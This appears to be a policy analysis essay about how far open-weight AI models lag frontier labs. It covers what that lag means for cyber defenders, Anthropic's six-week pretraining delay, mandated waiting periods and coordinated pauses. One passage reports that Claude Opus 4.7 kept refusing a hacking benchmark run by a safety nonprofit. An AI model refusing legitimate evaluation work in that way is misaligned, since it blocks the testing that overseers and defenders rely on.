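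Faster progress does not necessarily shorten the warning for any single danger, though. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as being able to break into a company network, and followers cross it four months after leaders, defenders have four months to prepare regardless of how fast models improve.

Faster progress gives defenders less time between new dangers. Suppose a new danger appears every 8 points. At 1.15 points a month, one appears about every seven months. If followers lag by four months, defenders have about three months to recover after followers reach one danger and before the next appears. At 2.2 points a month, the next danger appears after 3.6 months, before followers have reached the last one.

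The size of the lead also matters less when the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Once anyone can download a model that breaks into company networks, the danger exists whether the best closed model is two months ahead or ten. Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put less effort into guardrails and export bans. This is sensible advice for the long run, but in the meantime a temporary restriction can still determine whether defenders patch a flaw before attackers can use it.

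The leaders' position does matter if defenders use better models than attackers do, but open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both access to the same class of tools. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Closed models can be useless for this work without special access. The safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web.

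Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Glasswing's results support his point for organisations with few technical staff, because even free reports from a leading model went unanswered for months. Palo Alto Networks' results suggest that large companies can keep up much better.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

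The lag also limits how long leading developers can pause alone before others catch up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

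On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. If all the leading developers had then stopped for six weeks while followers kept advancing at the frontier's previous pace, the lead would have shrunk by 42 days' worth of progress, to 51.

The backward-looking lag would not show this. After six weeks, followers would have reached the level the frontier had 51 days before the pause, which would then be 93 days old. Until followers caught up, the lag would stay at 93 days and only the score gap would shrink.

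The real delay was much smaller than this example. It affected one stage of training at one company, while OpenAI and Google could carry on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. A six-week pause in pretraining has such a small effect mainly because Anthropic's research continues. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to develop them further. Outsiders can't tell, although the independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to.

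The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
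| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. They all assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout. The figures for 60 to 90 days also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The estimate of two to three days covers only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If Anthropic uses that time to improve security and prevents a single theft of weights, the delay could preserve months of lead.

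### If followers depend on the leaders

A pause lasts longer if followers learn from the leaders' outputs, since they would slow down too. Let s be the share of the followers' speed that depends on new outputs from the leaders. If all the leaders stop, followers keep advancing at 1 − s times their normal speed and catch up after

L ÷ (1 − s) months

With a lag of three months, independent followers (s = 0) catch up in three months. Followers need six months if half their speed depends on the leaders, a year if three quarters of it does, and never catch up if all of it does.

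Nobody has measured s. The formula treats it as constant, but followers could keep learning from models already public and might not slow down until they got close to the leaders. The formula also assumes that every leader takes part. If Anthropic stopped alone, followers could switch to OpenAI's models.

If followers depend on learning from the leader's outputs, a pause in releases would matter more than a pause in training. Anthropic could keep improving a model internally while followers had no outputs from it to learn from, so its real lead would grow. But the public would know less about what the best models could do, and defenders who aren't among the company's partners would wait longer to use them. Holding back a release would not slow followers that develop their models independently.

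The leaders are also partly responsible for how fast the followers advance, because the followers depend on them. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence over how carefully other companies behave.

### Whether a few months are enough

The case for caution by frontier developers is strongest when they would use the time for tasks with a clear end. A few months are enough to put a browser on weekly updates, improve a misuse filter or fix the worst flaws in a company's own software. A company with a three-month lead could take six weeks for such work and still have half its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

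The same lead is far too short if the job takes years. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans reliably does what people intend. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

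In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

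Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, and a better estimate of the lag would not settle that disagreement. Even the longest lead Amodei mentions, 12 months, is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary.
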